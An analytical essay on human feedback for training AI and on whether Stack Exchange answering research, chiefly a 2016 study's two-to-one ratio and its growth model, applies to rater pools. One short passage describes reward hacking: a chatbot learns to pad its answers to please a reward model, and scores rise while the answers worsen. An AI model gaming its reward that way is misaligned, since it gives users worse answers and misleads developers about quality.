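# Volunteer question-and-answer communities as a model for human feedback on AI systems

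## Human feedback, peer production and the question that joins them

Human feedback on an AI system is people's judgements of its outputs, which developers use to train, evaluate or oversee the system. Most of it takes the form of preference comparisons, in which someone reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. Volunteer question-and-answer communities are websites where unpaid people answer strangers' questions and vote on one another's answers. The best known is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. Both AI feedback and these communities depend on many people each giving a little judgement. The communities do this in public, while AI companies publish very little about how they collect feedback, which makes the communities a tempting model for feedback on AI.

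### From a choice to a training signal

A language model that has had only its first stage of training just continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then went on about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of those later stages. Developers first train a model to respond to questions, then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an answer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

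A rater (anyone who judges AI output, paid or not) reads a prompt and two answers, usually from the model in training or a closely related one, and marks a preference. Some early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which has no middle position and so doesn't allow ties. A five-point scale does. Training commonly uses only which answer won, so the strength of the preference is often lost.

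When a rater picks one of two answers, the choice shows only that the rater preferred it to the other, and both may be right or both wrong. Developers accept such limited information because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

The reward model gives each answer a single number. To connect those numbers with the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

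P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. In training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, or about 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. A surprising choice therefore changes the model's parameters more than an expected one. Over many comparisons, training raises the scores of the kinds of answer that raters tend to choose.

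Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same 73 per cent, since only the difference enters the formula. A score means nothing on its own, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a proxy, to be tested on comparisons held back from training. It also matters a good deal who the raters are, because the formula has no term for the person who chose. If half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, the reward model fits one set of scores to all of them, a compromise that may suit neither half.

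Researchers still use this formula. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, NVIDIA's researchers used it to train an existing 72-billion-parameter language model on human preference pairs. They went through the data only once because they found that further passes did not help.

The last step requires no new human ratings. The developers take a fresh batch of prompts, have the language model write several answers to each, score the answers with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A modest number of human choices thus shapes the scores of a much larger number of answers, and any quirks in those choices affect the scores too. If raters favour long answers, the reward model gives long answers higher scores, and the chatbot learns to pad its answers. If the optimisation goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers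 get worse, so developers usually penalise the model for straying far from its original behaviour.

Human choices are no longer the only possible input. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of the check. They also use AI feedback, in which another AI model makes the judgements instead of a person. Lambert reports that preference data from AI models performs about as well as human data in academic work, but that the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.

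### Who does the rating

The four kinds of rater who supply these choices differ in what they get in return. Volunteers get only whatever satisfaction the project offers. They choose what to rate and when to stop.

Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, come to use AI models for free and judge the answers as they do so. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and says which is better or calls it a tie. Commercial products collect similar judgements from their own customers. ChatGPT has sometimes shown two answers and asked the user to choose, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user selects.

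Crowd workers do small tasks for small payments through online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The quality of their work depends heavily on who manages it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) cites several studies in which crowd workers labelled data about as well as experts, but it also warns that unreliable workers are a bigger risk in crowdsourcing than elsewhere. The usual defences are to give the same item to several people and to mix in control questions with known answers.

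Contracted experts make the judgments that need training, such as deciding which of two proofs is sound. AI companies typically find them through specialist data vendors, and the process is slow and expensive. According to Lambert, buyers of mathematical or coding data have to book it weeks ahead and agree on long written instructions with the vendor. A contract he considers small, at about half a million dollars, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and much of the early material is thrown away.

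Professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular language models. Lambert says it is an open question whether their judgements resemble those of the people who will use the models. It is also unclear how they compare with those of volunteers. He also asks whether ranking answers all day changes what a person prefers. Contract workers have a reason to carry on when they get bored, whereas volunteers can leave.

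### Commons-based peer production

The standard theory of why unpaid strangers do useful work together comes from *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (Benkler, 2002). The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because giving orders is sometimes cheaper than striking bargains. But most of the programmers who wrote Linux, a free operating system, had neither a boss telling them what to write nor a buyer offering a price for it, and Linux still competed with the products of very large companies.

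Benkler called this third way of organising work commons-based peer production. People make a shared, freely usable good through contributions they choose themselves, without managers or wages directing them. He argued that its main advantage is better information about who should do what. A manager has to guess who would be good at each task, and talent, mood and spare time vary too much for the guess to be reliable. Under self-selection, contributors choose their own tasks and decide when to stop, so the person with the best information makes the decision. Plenty of people still overrate themselves, and Benkler observed that practically every successful project filters out the poor work that results, by peer review or by statistics.

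He named three conditions that a project has to meet. It must be modular, so that people can work on separate pieces at different times. Most of the pieces should be small, because people need little motivation to do a small task; he thought novels would be hard to write this way. And putting the pieces together, which includes rejecting the bad ones, must take little effort. He added that a project does better if it offers tasks of several sizes, so that a person with five spare minutes and a person with a free weekend can both find something to do. That remark, which he made almost in passing, is the closest the theory comes to addressing the balance between routine contributions, which are quick and easy, and difficult ones, which take time or expertise.

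His clearest example is a rating task. NASA's Clickworkers project asked the public to mark craters on maps of Mars, a job for a trained scientist. More than 85,000 people visited in the first six months and the site recorded 1.9 million entries, many of them deliberate repeats of the same crater so that errors would average out. People who visited only once did 37 per cent of the work. The computed consensus was nearly indistinguishable from the markings of a geologist with years of experience. Craters suit this method because each one is either there or it isn't. Averaging helps much less with a question that most of the crowd gets wrong in the same way.

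Of the three conditions, easy integration has proved the hardest to maintain. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) identifies some process for accepting or rejecting contributions as a feature that all successful projects share. Such a process can turn away good contributions without its operators noticing. Benjamin Mako Hill, who studies these communities at the University of Washington, described one example to Joseph (2025), in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*. A fan site's new barriers stopped more than 70 per cent of bad contributions but also cut good ones by 20 to 40 per cent, and nobody there had noticed the loss. Hill has found that successful sites typically grow steeply for five to seven years, after which new content slowly declines. He attributes the decline to sites making it harder to get contributions accepted, rather than to a shortage of easy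 work, because attempts to contribute keep rising.

Benkler also separated making content from checking it. First someone produces an "utterance", his word for any meaningful statement, from an encyclopedia article to a comment. Then someone has to establish whether it is relevant and credible, which he called "relevance/accreditation". (He listed distribution as well, but online that costs almost nothing.) Benkler treats making and checking as functions that any piece of information needs, whatever the age of the site, whereas *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) presents them as two phases in a community's growth.

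He argued that volunteers can do the checking too. On Slashdot, a technology news site, the software picked moderators from among regular users in good standing and gave each of them five points to use within three days to raise or lower the scores of other people's comments. Other volunteers then rated the moderators. Google collected judgements without asking anyone for them, by counting each link from one web page to another as a vote for the second page. The people who made the links were improving their own sites, and the ranking was a by-product. Arena's visitors fall somewhere between Slashdot's moderators and the people who made those links, because they know they are voting but come to the site for other reasons.

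### How a Stack Exchange site works

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow in 2008, after a trial with a few hundred developers. In *Stack Overflow Launches* (2008), a post on his blog Joel on Software, Spolsky wrote that the best answers to most questions quickly collected votes. The design spread to Stack Exchange, a network of about two hundred sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. Each site has its own volunteer moderators and sets many of its own rules.

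According to Skeptics Stack Exchange's *Help Center*, anybody can ask or answer a question, and votes move the best answers to the top of the page. The asker can also accept one answer, which puts a green tick beside it. In Joel on Software's *Announcing Stack Overflow for Teams*, Spolsky treated that tick as a large part of the appeal. Someone who writes documentation hopes it will help somebody one day, whereas someone who answers a question helps a particular person now and can stop once the tick appears.

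Votes also change a user's reputation, a running score shown beside their name. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, in the version for the company's private-team product, lists the point values. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points, a downvote removes 2, and acceptance adds 15, so an accepted answer with three upvotes earns 45. A user can gain at most 200 points a day from votes and edits combined. Users gain privileges as their reputation grows, and those at the highest level have many of the moderators' tools.

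Two features of the points system matter for a comparison with AI feedback. First, an upvote earns the same points regardless of difficulty, whether the answer is a one-line reminder or an afternoon's work. The main exception is the bounty, a sum of their own points that users can offer for an answer to a particular question. Second, the system gives points almost entirely for making content. Voters gain nothing for an upvote and lose a point for downvoting an answer, and askers gain 2 points for accepting an answer. Checking happens largely because people already reading the answers don't mind clicking.

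### Does what sustains answering also sustain rating?

A rater pool, the group of people who supply judgements to one AI system, has a similar mix of easy and hard work. Many comparisons are easy because one answer is polite and the other rude, or because one does not address the question. Some are hard, such as a choice between two plausible diagnoses or two long pieces of code. Like the reputation tariff, the reward model's formula does not account for this difference, since each comparison enters the training as one pair, whether it took ten seconds or an hour.

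According to research on Stack Exchange, its communities grow best when users who lean towards routine questions outnumber those who lean towards difficult ones by about two to one. The finding concerns people who write answers. If it also held for rater pools, developers could use it to decide whom to recruit, and roughly in what proportion. In a rater pool, however, the machine writes the answers and people only check them, which on Stack Exchange is barely rewarded and mostly done in passing. Raters have no asker to help and get no green tick for an accepted answer. Many are paid to do tasks that somebody else chose, so they lack the self-selection central to Benkler's account. Stack Overflow has also lost most of its new questions since AI systems began answering them. It is not yet known how far the two-to-one finding holds for the volunteers it describes, or whether anything like it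 applies to people who only judge answers.

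## Routine and difficult answering in 110 Stack Exchange communities

The two-to-one ratio comes from *The Role of Diverse Strategies in Sustainable Knowledge Production*, a 2016 PLOS ONE paper by Wu, Baggio and Janssen. They asked how thousands of strangers keep producing something free when any of them could use it without contributing. Controlled online experiments had suggested that people cooperate more when they can choose whom they work with, but these lasted about an hour and paid the participants. Wu and colleagues argued that choosing partners is not enough to sustain a community for years, and that its members must also take on different kinds of work.

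### How the study sorted users

In January 2014 the researchers downloaded Stack Exchange's public archive, with the logs of 110 communities. The smallest, a site about the Italian language, was two months old and had 374 users, 194 questions and 387 answers. The largest, Stack Overflow, had gathered 2,728,224 users, 6,474,687 questions and 11,540,788 answers since July 2008. Stack Overflow has more than nine in ten of the users in the data, but it counts as only one point out of 110 in the comparisons between sites.

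Stack Exchange doesn't label questions by difficulty, so Wu and colleagues estimated it from how many answers a question already had when a user replied, treating a higher count as a sign of a harder question. They averaged these counts across all of a user's answers on a site and compared that average with the mean for all the site's users. Users below the mean are Type A, who lean towards routine questions, and the rest are Type B, who lean towards difficult ones.

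Wu and colleagues give the example of user 53, who answered five questions on the astronomy site. When user 53 replied, the questions already had 1, 0, 0, 0 and 3 answers, an average of 0.8. The site's mean was 0.5, so user 53 is type B. Wu and colleagues then checked how well the individual answers fit the label. Only the questions with 1 and 3 earlier answers are above 0.5, so the consistency score is 2/5, or 0.4. Most of user 53's answers went to questions that nobody had answered yet, and the label depends on the question with three earlier answers. Without that question, the average would be 0.25 and user 53 would be type A. Many labels must be this fragile, because the median user gave only two answers on a site.

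User 53 was active on 23 sites, as type A on 13 of them and type B on 10. To score loyalty across sites, Wu and colleagues took the larger share, 13/23, and rescaled it so that an even split gives 0 and complete loyalty to one type gives 1:

(13/23 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.13

Average consistency within a site ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Average loyalty across sites was 0.4 among people active on more than three. Wu and colleagues concluded that users keep to one type within a community but change type between communities, because their skills differ from subject to subject. User 53, for example, took on crowded questions in astronomy and fresh ones in poker.

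The two scores are on different scales, though. Without the rescaling, 0.4 means that the average user had the same type on 70 per cent of their sites, which is similar to the 65 to 75 per cent consistency within a site. But someone active on four sites who got each label by tossing a coin would, on average, have the more common label on 69 per cent of them. So a person's type on one site is little or no guide to their type on another. The finding that people are consistent within a site is less certain, because Wu and colleagues give no chance level for it and a user with a single answer scores 1 automatically, although they do report that the average hardly changes with the number of answers a user gave. Someone recruiting "type A people" for a new community or a rater pool could not rely on their label from another site.

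### Acceptance, waiting and size

On Stack Overflow, 63 per cent of the answerers were type A. They chose newer and easier questions than type B users of the same skill, and askers accepted a larger share of their answers.

Wu and colleagues then compared the share of type A users on each of the 110 sites with two signs of a healthy community, the fraction of questions for which the asker had accepted an answer and the median time between posting a question and accepting an answer.

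On sites where the share of type A users was ten percentage points higher, about five fewer questions in every hundred had an accepted answer (slope −0.48). If there were no relation, a slope this steep would turn up about three times in a hundred (p = 0.029). Sites with more type A users also had shorter waits, but the evidence for this is weak. After Wu and colleagues removed one outlying site, the p-value was 0.107, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Wu and colleagues nevertheless present both correlations as effects in their abstract, with type A users cutting the wait and type B users raising the acceptance rate.

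On Stack Overflow, type A users had the higher acceptance rate, but sites with a larger share of type A users tended to have lower acceptance rates. Both can be true because a user's rate counts answers, and someone who replies first has few rivals, whereas a site's rate counts questions. Still, the case that type B users supply the quality depends entirely on the comparison between sites, and the results for individual users on Stack Overflow, the largest site, suggest the opposite.

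The ratio comes from a third comparison, between the share of type A users and the size of the community. Wu and colleagues took the share at the biggest site, Stack Overflow, as the optimum, which was 0.63. But Stack Overflow may be the biggest for other reasons, since it opened before any other site in the network and serves programmers, who are numerous and have always been quick to ask for help online. If its share had been 0.55, the same method would have given an optimum of 0.55. They also plotted the monthly questions and answers of all 110 sites, coloured by distance from 0.63, and observed that sites further away grew less sustainably. They report no statistical test of that pattern, although it is the paper's main claim.

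A share of 0.63 means 63 type A users for every 37 of type B, which is 1.7 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. Wu and colleagues seem to have been unsure how to round it. In the abstract of the preprint, *The Dynamics of Collaborative Knowledge Production* (Wu, Baggio and Janssen, 2015), they call for twice as many type A users as type B, but in the main text they describe the same 0.63 as a ratio of 3:2, which is slightly closer. The journal version has 2:1 throughout.

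The rounding would hardly matter if the study did not also draw conclusions from very small differences. Wu and colleagues chose three sites to illustrate good and bad mixtures:

| Site | Share of type A users | Type A users per type B user | Diagnosis in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 1.7 | Balanced, with sustained growth |
| Game development | 0.62 | 1.6 | Too many type B users; questions outrun answers |
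| Astronomy | 0.67 | 2.0 | Too many type A users; few new questions |

Game development differs from the optimum by one percentage point. With labels as unstable as user 53's, a gap this small seems unlikely to determine whether a community succeeds, or to reappear in a fresh sample of the same users. (The paper's introduction names the electronics site as the example with too many type B users, but the results use game development instead.) Astronomy is a bigger problem for the paper, because it is the only one of the three communities with a true two-to-one ratio, yet the paper uses it as the example of a community out of balance.

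Wu and colleagues support the optimum with a network model in which type B users attract new questions and type A users spread the answers more evenly. They add that astronomy is an old subject and game development a fashionable one, so neither tradition nor fashion guarantees success, but three hand-picked sites can't establish that. A young field produces new questions quickly because its tools keep changing, which would explain game development's surplus of questions regardless of who answers them.

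### Does a crowded question mean a difficult one?

Users who reply early count as type A by definition, so the finding that sites with many type A users have shorter waiting times may be circular. The tendency of individual type A users to answer newer questions is largely circular, because a question without answers is usually new.

Comparing sites is less simple because the measure records the order of the answers but not their timing. A question with four answers supplies the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 whether the answers arrived within an hour or over a year. A fast site therefore doesn't automatically have more type A users, so a solid link between type A users and short waits would have been informative, but a p-value of 0.107 is poor evidence for one.

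Ignoring how long a question has been open causes a worse problem in other cases. If a question has defeated everyone for three years and has no answers, whoever finally solves it gets a count of 0, which marks the work as routine. Someone who adds a thirteenth answer to a loosely worded request for advice gets credit for taking on something hard. The number of answers depends a good deal on how many different answers a question allows. *The Size Conundrum* (Dev, Geigle and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a question about people's favourite book, which can take any number of answers, and a simple equation, which has one solution.

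The share of type A users, 0.63, also doesn't measure how much of a site's work is easy. The counts can't go below zero but can go very high, so a few people who often answer crowded questions pull the mean up, and most users end up below it. Suppose six of ten users have an average of 0, three have an average of 1 and one has an average of 2. The mean is 0.5 and six of the ten are type A, a ratio of 3:2, although nobody in the example has any particular taste for maintenance work. The mean is also relative to the site. If everybody on a site began to answer questions that had one more answer than before, the mean would rise by one and nobody would change type.

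This lopsidedness could even produce the link with acceptance. On a site where most questions get one answer, nearly every user averages zero and a few late repliers raise the mean slightly, so the share of type A users is very high. Askers on such a site have fewer answers to choose from, so they would probably accept fewer whatever the answerers preferred. Wu and colleagues report no analysis that holds the number of answers per question constant, so this explanation remains possible.

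To defend the measure, Wu and colleagues checked it on Stack Overflow with TrueSkill, an algorithm that estimates the skill of game players from who beat whom. *Question Difficulty Estimation in Community Question Answering Services* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2013) had adapted TrueSkill to question-and-answer sites by treating questions and users as competitors, so that a question that defeats skilled users gets a high difficulty score. Wu and colleagues calculated scores for 912,082 users and 3,771,021 questions. At every level of skill, type B users answered questions with higher difficulty scores than type A users did.

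This result supports using the number of earlier answers as a measure of difficulty, at least on Stack Overflow, because it correlates with an estimate that someone else designed to measure difficulty. It is less clear how far to trust that estimate. Wu and colleagues compared its skill scores with users' reputation points and found a correlation of 0.29, so reputation accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The correlation may be low because reputation is a poor measure of skill. In *Is Reputation on Stack Overflow Always a Good Indicator for Users' Expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues (2021) studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points and found that 13.8 per cent of them had earned most of their points by asking questions. The check also covers only one of the 110 sites, so we don't know whether questions with more answers are harder on the sites about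 cooking or Italian.

Even if the type A majority do answer easier questions, they are not necessarily the less expert group. Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, cite earlier evidence that users with high reputations tend to answer first. In their own data, which cover millions of Stack Exchange answers from 2008 to 2014, when a user wrote just one answer in a sitting, askers accepted about 39 per cent of those from veterans and 22 per cent of those from novices. If veterans often answer first, the type A group contains many of a site's best users doing quick work, which would explain its higher acceptance rate on Stack Overflow.

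### Prolific answerers and expert answerers

The idea behind the ratio, that a site needs both quick routine answers and slower expert ones, does not depend on this one measure. *Sparrows and Owls* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2014) had already divided Stack Overflow's answerers differently. The study covered questions about the programming language C#, the site's most discussed topic, which had drawn 1,071,750 answers from 117,113 people by September 2013. It classed the roughly 15,000 people with at least ten answers as sparrows. Across all of Stack Overflow, the 13 per cent of users who were this active wrote 87 per cent of the answers.

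To find the owls, the experts, they ignored volume and scored each answer on how high the voters ranked it and how many answers the question drew:

score = (1 / rank of the answer) × (answers to this question / average answers per question)

The average C# question had 2.27 answers, so the top answer to a question with four answers scored 4/2.27, or about 1.8, and the second-best answer scored half that. The 11,910 users who averaged at least 1 were classed as owls. Only 9.9 per cent of the most prolific tenth of the sparrows were also owls.

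This score has the same flaw as Wu and colleagues' measure, since the only answer to a very hard question earns 1/2.27, or 0.44. But Yang and colleagues also looked at how long askers had waited before accepting an answer. Owls answered questions that had taken longer to settle and that more people had viewed. Sparrows answered easier and less popular questions, apparently to collect points, and gave many people a fast reply. Yang and colleagues thought the hardest questions didn't necessarily get the most answers, which is another reason to doubt that the number of answers measures difficulty.

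*Sparrows and Owls* supports a division of labour, but not any particular ratio. The ratio in the study was about 1.3 to 1 (fifteen thousand sparrows to 11,910 owls), but some people are both and most of the 117,113 answerers are neither. The study covers one topic on one site, so it can't show that a different mixture would have meant slower growth. It does suggest that the mixture changes by itself. Over the years the average sparrow became more active and the average owl less so, and Yang and colleagues inferred that reputation points retain sparrows better than owls. That is roughly what one would expect on a site that rewards easy answers as well as hard ones.

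Movshovitz-Attias, Steenkiste and Faloutsos (2013) argue in *Analysis of the Reputation System and User Contributions* that the success of these sites depends mainly on a small number of experts who write much of the helpful material. If they are right, a site should focus on keeping its experts and does not need to manage the ratio.

### What growth does to a site

Wu and colleagues judged mixtures by the size of the communities that had them, but Dev and colleagues give a reason to doubt that larger communities are better. They analysed 156 Stack Exchange sites as markets in which questions are the demand and answers the supply, using data up to September 2017. Stack Overflow cannot have been among these sites, because the largest had just under two million posts, far fewer than Stack Overflow already had in 2014.

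They tried several formulas from economics for predicting a site's monthly output, and the best was the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to relate a factory's production to its labour and capital. For Academia, the site about university life, it gives:

answers = 6.93 × questions^0.18 × answerers^0.65

The exponents imply that, for a fixed number of questions, 1 per cent more answerers would write 0.65 per cent more answers, and twice as many would write about 57 per cent more. Doubling both answerers and questions would produce about 78 per cent more answers. Answers increase more slowly than participants because most people who join a large site contribute little, while a stable core of long-standing members still writes a large share of the answers.

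This affects questions less, since the typical newcomer asks more than they answer. On most sites, especially those with more than 500 active people a month, the ratio of answers to questions therefore fell as the number of users rose. On Super User, a site about personal computers, a 1 per cent increase in users went with a 0.95 per cent decrease in the ratio. The fractions of questions with any answer and with an accepted answer also declined on most sites. There were exceptions, such as the theoretical computer science site, where a 1 per cent increase in users went with a 0.8 per cent increase in the ratio of answers to questions.

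Dev and colleagues found that the number of answers per question fell on most sites that grew, so the same decline on the game development site probably needs no special explanation. Wu and colleagues attributed it to a slight excess of type B users. The mix of users associated with the largest community may also be associated with more people getting no answer.

Dev and colleagues cite the 2016 study for the importance of diverse strategies, and they assert, without testing it, that low-effort and high-effort activities must grow in proportion for a site to survive. Their example of low effort is voting, whereas Wu and colleagues meant answering easy questions. The evidence from Dev and colleagues suggests that high-effort activity becomes scarce as a site grows, because the number of people willing to do it doesn't keep up with the rest. Their model takes the number of users as given, so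 it describes the consequences of growth but not its causes.

### Newcomers, askers and the shortage of good questions

One possible cause is how easily newcomers can establish themselves. Vargo, Tag and colleagues (2023) examined 32 large Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, in *Poverty Traps in Online Knowledge-Based Peer-Production Communities*. They suspected that the most valuable questions come early in a site's life, so early users collect votes on them for years while latecomers are left with less valuable ones.

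On all 32 sites, older questions had more upvotes, though the correlations were modest, ranging from 0.09 on Stack Overflow to 0.29 on the car repair site. To compare ordinary members, Vargo and colleagues then looked at users who had written between 10 and 20 answers, which excluded both the most prolific members and people who had tried the site once. On 31 of the 32 sites, those who had joined earlier had higher average scores per answer. On Stack Overflow, each additional year of membership was associated with a score about 17 per cent higher. The effect was strongest on the site for the typesetting system TeX, weak on Travel and absent on the site for role-playing games, where people presumably always have new questions to ask.

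Some of this advantage must come from age alone, since an answer from 2010 has had more time to gather votes than one from 2020. Vargo and colleagues did not control for when people wrote their answers or measure whether discouraged newcomers left. They do show that an identical contribution record tends to be worth less to a newer member. Easy questions are the most likely to have been answered already, so the supply of routine work probably shrinks as a site ages, leaving beginners with fewer easy ways to start. Such a site could have a perfect ratio among its current answerers and still fail to replace them.

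Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (2020), in *From Asking to Answering*, studied how askers become answerers on Stack Overflow. Among 1,188,419 users with at least five posts, 31.5 per cent had never answered a question, and the share of new members who posted an answer within two years was falling. Most people who answered once did so again, which suggests that the first answer is the hurdle. Users were less likely to post a first answer in larger subcommunities, such as those around popular programming languages, and in those where downvotes were common. These findings are also correlations, but they concern the supply of answerers rather than the balance between easy and hard questions, and they suggest that size and hostility are obstacles.

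The 2016 study also left out most participants, because its types describe only people who answer, and most users ask something and leave. *Activity Archetypes in Question-and-Answer (Q&A) Websites* (Santos, Walk and colleagues, 2018) grouped the users of 50 Stack Exchange sites by how often they were active. On average, 88.4 per cent appeared once, typically with a single question and a comment or two, and only 0.2 per cent belonged to the most active group. Answerers depend on occasional askers for questions, whatever the mix of answerer types. Thriving sites had substantial numbers of these askers, and sites that lacked them developed poorly. Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, because a site with many good answers shows up in web searches and attracts passers-by.

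Comparing sites on the same subject would help to separate these causes. In *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A Communities*, Vranić, Tomašević and colleagues (2023) studied four pairs of sites, on physics, astronomy, economics and literature. In each pair, one community was active and the other had closed. They compared trust among users and the network of contacts between them. Because both sites in a pair share a subject, the subject cannot explain why one stayed active and the other closed. The 110 communities in the 2016 study differ in subject, age and potential audience, any of which could make a site large even without a good mixing ratio.

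## The growth model behind the two-to-one ratio

The comparison of 110 sites could not show why one mix of answerers makes a community grow more than another. Wu and colleagues tried to explain this with a mathematical model, from which they derived an optimal share of routine answering. If the derivation were sound, the ratio would no longer depend on Stack Overflow, the only site that gave the figure of 0.63. It would also give some reason to apply the ratio elsewhere, since the model describes how people choose tasks and includes nothing specific to programming.

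### Questions as a network

In the model, each question is a node. When someone answers several questions in a day, a link joins each question to the one they answered next. A person who answers questions 1, 2 and 3 creates one link between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. The number of links a question has is its degree, k. A question with many answers has many links, so k stands in for the number of answers, and thus for difficulty. Degrees are usually small. Using the same data, Wu and Janssen (2015) found in *Attention Dynamics in Collaborative Knowledge Creation* that the highest degree among 15,717 questions on the physics site was 22.

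Equation 1 gives the probability that a new question becomes linked to an existing one of degree k:

p(k) = f × (1/k) / Σ(1/k) + (1 − f) × k / Σk

Here f is the share of answering behaviour that is type A, and Σ sums over the existing questions. The second half is "preferential attachment", in which nodes gain links in proportion to the number they already have. Barabási and Albert introduced it in 1999 in *Emergence of scaling in random networks*. The first half is the reverse, and comes from Sevim and Rikvold's *Effects of Preference for Attachment to Low-degree Nodes on the Degree Distributions*. They had food webs in mind, where a prey species that already feeds many predators has less to offer the next one. Wu and colleagues apply it to answerers who avoid crowded questions.

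If a site has three questions, of degrees 1, 2 and 4, their chances of getting the next link are 57, 29 and 14 per cent respectively under pure type A behaviour (f = 1). Under pure type B behaviour (f = 0), the chances are 14, 29 and 57 per cent. With f at 0.63, the least answered question has a 41 per cent chance and the most answered has a 30 per cent chance.

Wu and colleagues contradict this equation in the text just before it, where they pair type A with preferential attachment and type B with the reverse. *Correction* (Wu, Baggio and Janssen, 2016), a notice published that December, changed only the order of the figures, so the contradiction remains. The equation is the better guide, because type A users are by definition those who choose questions with few answers and because everything that follows depends on it.

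Equation 2 describes the network that results after a long time:

share of questions with k links ~ k^(−α), where α = (3 − f) / (1 − f)

The sign ~ means "in proportion to". If α is 3, questions with 20 links are an eighth as common as questions with 10, and if α is 5, they are a thirty-second as common. More type A behaviour means a larger α and a more even spread of answers. Wu and Janssen derive the formula by following a single question as the site grows to N questions. They find that its number of links grows as N^((1 − f)/2). When the site quadruples in size, the oldest questions' links double if f is 0 and increase by about 29 per cent if f is 0.63.

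### From links to growth

So far nothing in the model makes a community grow. For that, Wu and colleagues assume that people post a new question when they search the web, find a similar question with many answers, and still don't have what they need. Heavily answered questions therefore breed new ones. Equation 3 gives the expected "attractiveness" of a question:

E(k) = Σ k × p(k) ~ N^((1 − f)/2)

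Equation 4 turns this into ΔN, the number of new questions a day:

ΔN ~ N^η, where η = (3 − f)/2 + g

Each of the N existing questions produces E(k) × N^g new ones, and the exponents add up to η. The parameter g covers any other effect of a site's size on how much people ask. Wu and colleagues don't explain what g represents or give its value.

Equation 5 concerns Δm, the number of links each new question receives:

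Δm ~ N^δ, where δ = (f − 1)/2 + h

Wu and colleagues assume that new questions compete for a limited number of answers, so each question gets fewer answers on a site where questions are added faster. They divide a constant by E(k) and multiply the result by N^h, where h is a second unexplained effect of size. This fits poorly with the derivation of equation 2, which assumes that every new question arrives with the same number of links.

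Equation 6 combines the two. ΔM is the number of new links a day, in effect the number of new answers:

ΔM ~ ΔN^γ, where γ = δ/η + 1 = (1 + g + h) / η

If γ is 1, a doubling of new questions goes with a doubling of new answers. If it is below 1, answers fall behind.

Wu and colleagues find a trade-off in these formulas. More type B behaviour raises η, so the site attracts more questions, and more type A behaviour raises δ, so each question gets more answers. They conclude that a share of f = 3 + 2g maximises γ and so matches the growth of answers to that of questions.

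### Why the equations give no optimum

The formula for η gives zero when f = 3 + 2g. Since γ is a fraction with η in the denominator and no f in the numerator, it has no maximum at that point. It grows without limit as f approaches the point from one side, is undefined at the point, and has the opposite sign on the other side. The table shows this for g = −1.185, which puts the claimed optimum at 0.63, and h = 0.285, chosen to keep the numbers simple.

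| Share of type A behaviour (f) | η | γ | If new questions double, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.1 | 1 | double |
| 0.53 | 0.05 | 2 | rise fourfold |
| 0.62 | 0.005 | 20 | rise about a millionfold |
| 0.63 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| 0.64 | −0.005 | −20 | fall to about a millionth |
| 0.73 | −0.05 | −2 | fall to a quarter |

The breakdown occurs because Equation 6 relates new answers to new questions through the size of the site. When η is zero, the number of new questions is the same at every size, so it carries no information about size and can't be linked to the number of new answers.

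For answers to keep pace with questions, γ must equal 1, so maximising it was the wrong goal in any case. Setting γ = 1 means δ = 0 and therefore f = 1 − 2h, so the best share would depend entirely on h. If h = 0, the best share is 1, which means a community with no type B behaviour. A best share of 0.63 requires h = 0.185. The two conditions cannot both hold at 0.63, because η and δ would then both be zero and equation 6 would give 0/0.

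A more basic problem shows up if one multiplies new questions by links per question to get the total number of new answers. E(k) appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so it cancels, and what remains is

ΔM ~ N^(1 + g + h)

In this model, two communities of the same size produce the same number of answers whatever their members prefer. The mix of users affects only how many questions those answers are spread across. Type B behaviour brings in more questions, and nothing in the model makes disappointed askers leave, so the community with no type A behaviour grows fastest. An optimal mix can exist only if too much of either behaviour does harm, and Wu and colleagues left out the harm done by unanswered questions.

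Their own measurements give equation 6 little support. Across the 110 sites, the mean values were −0.04 for η, −0.08 for δ and 0.71 for γ. The typical site is thus very close to the point where the formula breaks down, and the means of η and δ would put γ at 3. This mismatch doesn't refute the equation, because means of several quantities need not satisfy an equation that holds for each site separately. The measured exponents are more useful as plain descriptions. A δ of −0.08 means that each new question gets about 17 per cent fewer links on a site ten times larger, and a γ of 0.71 means that twice as many new questions bring about 64 per cent more answers. Both fit the finding by Dev and colleagues that answers fall behind as most sites grow.

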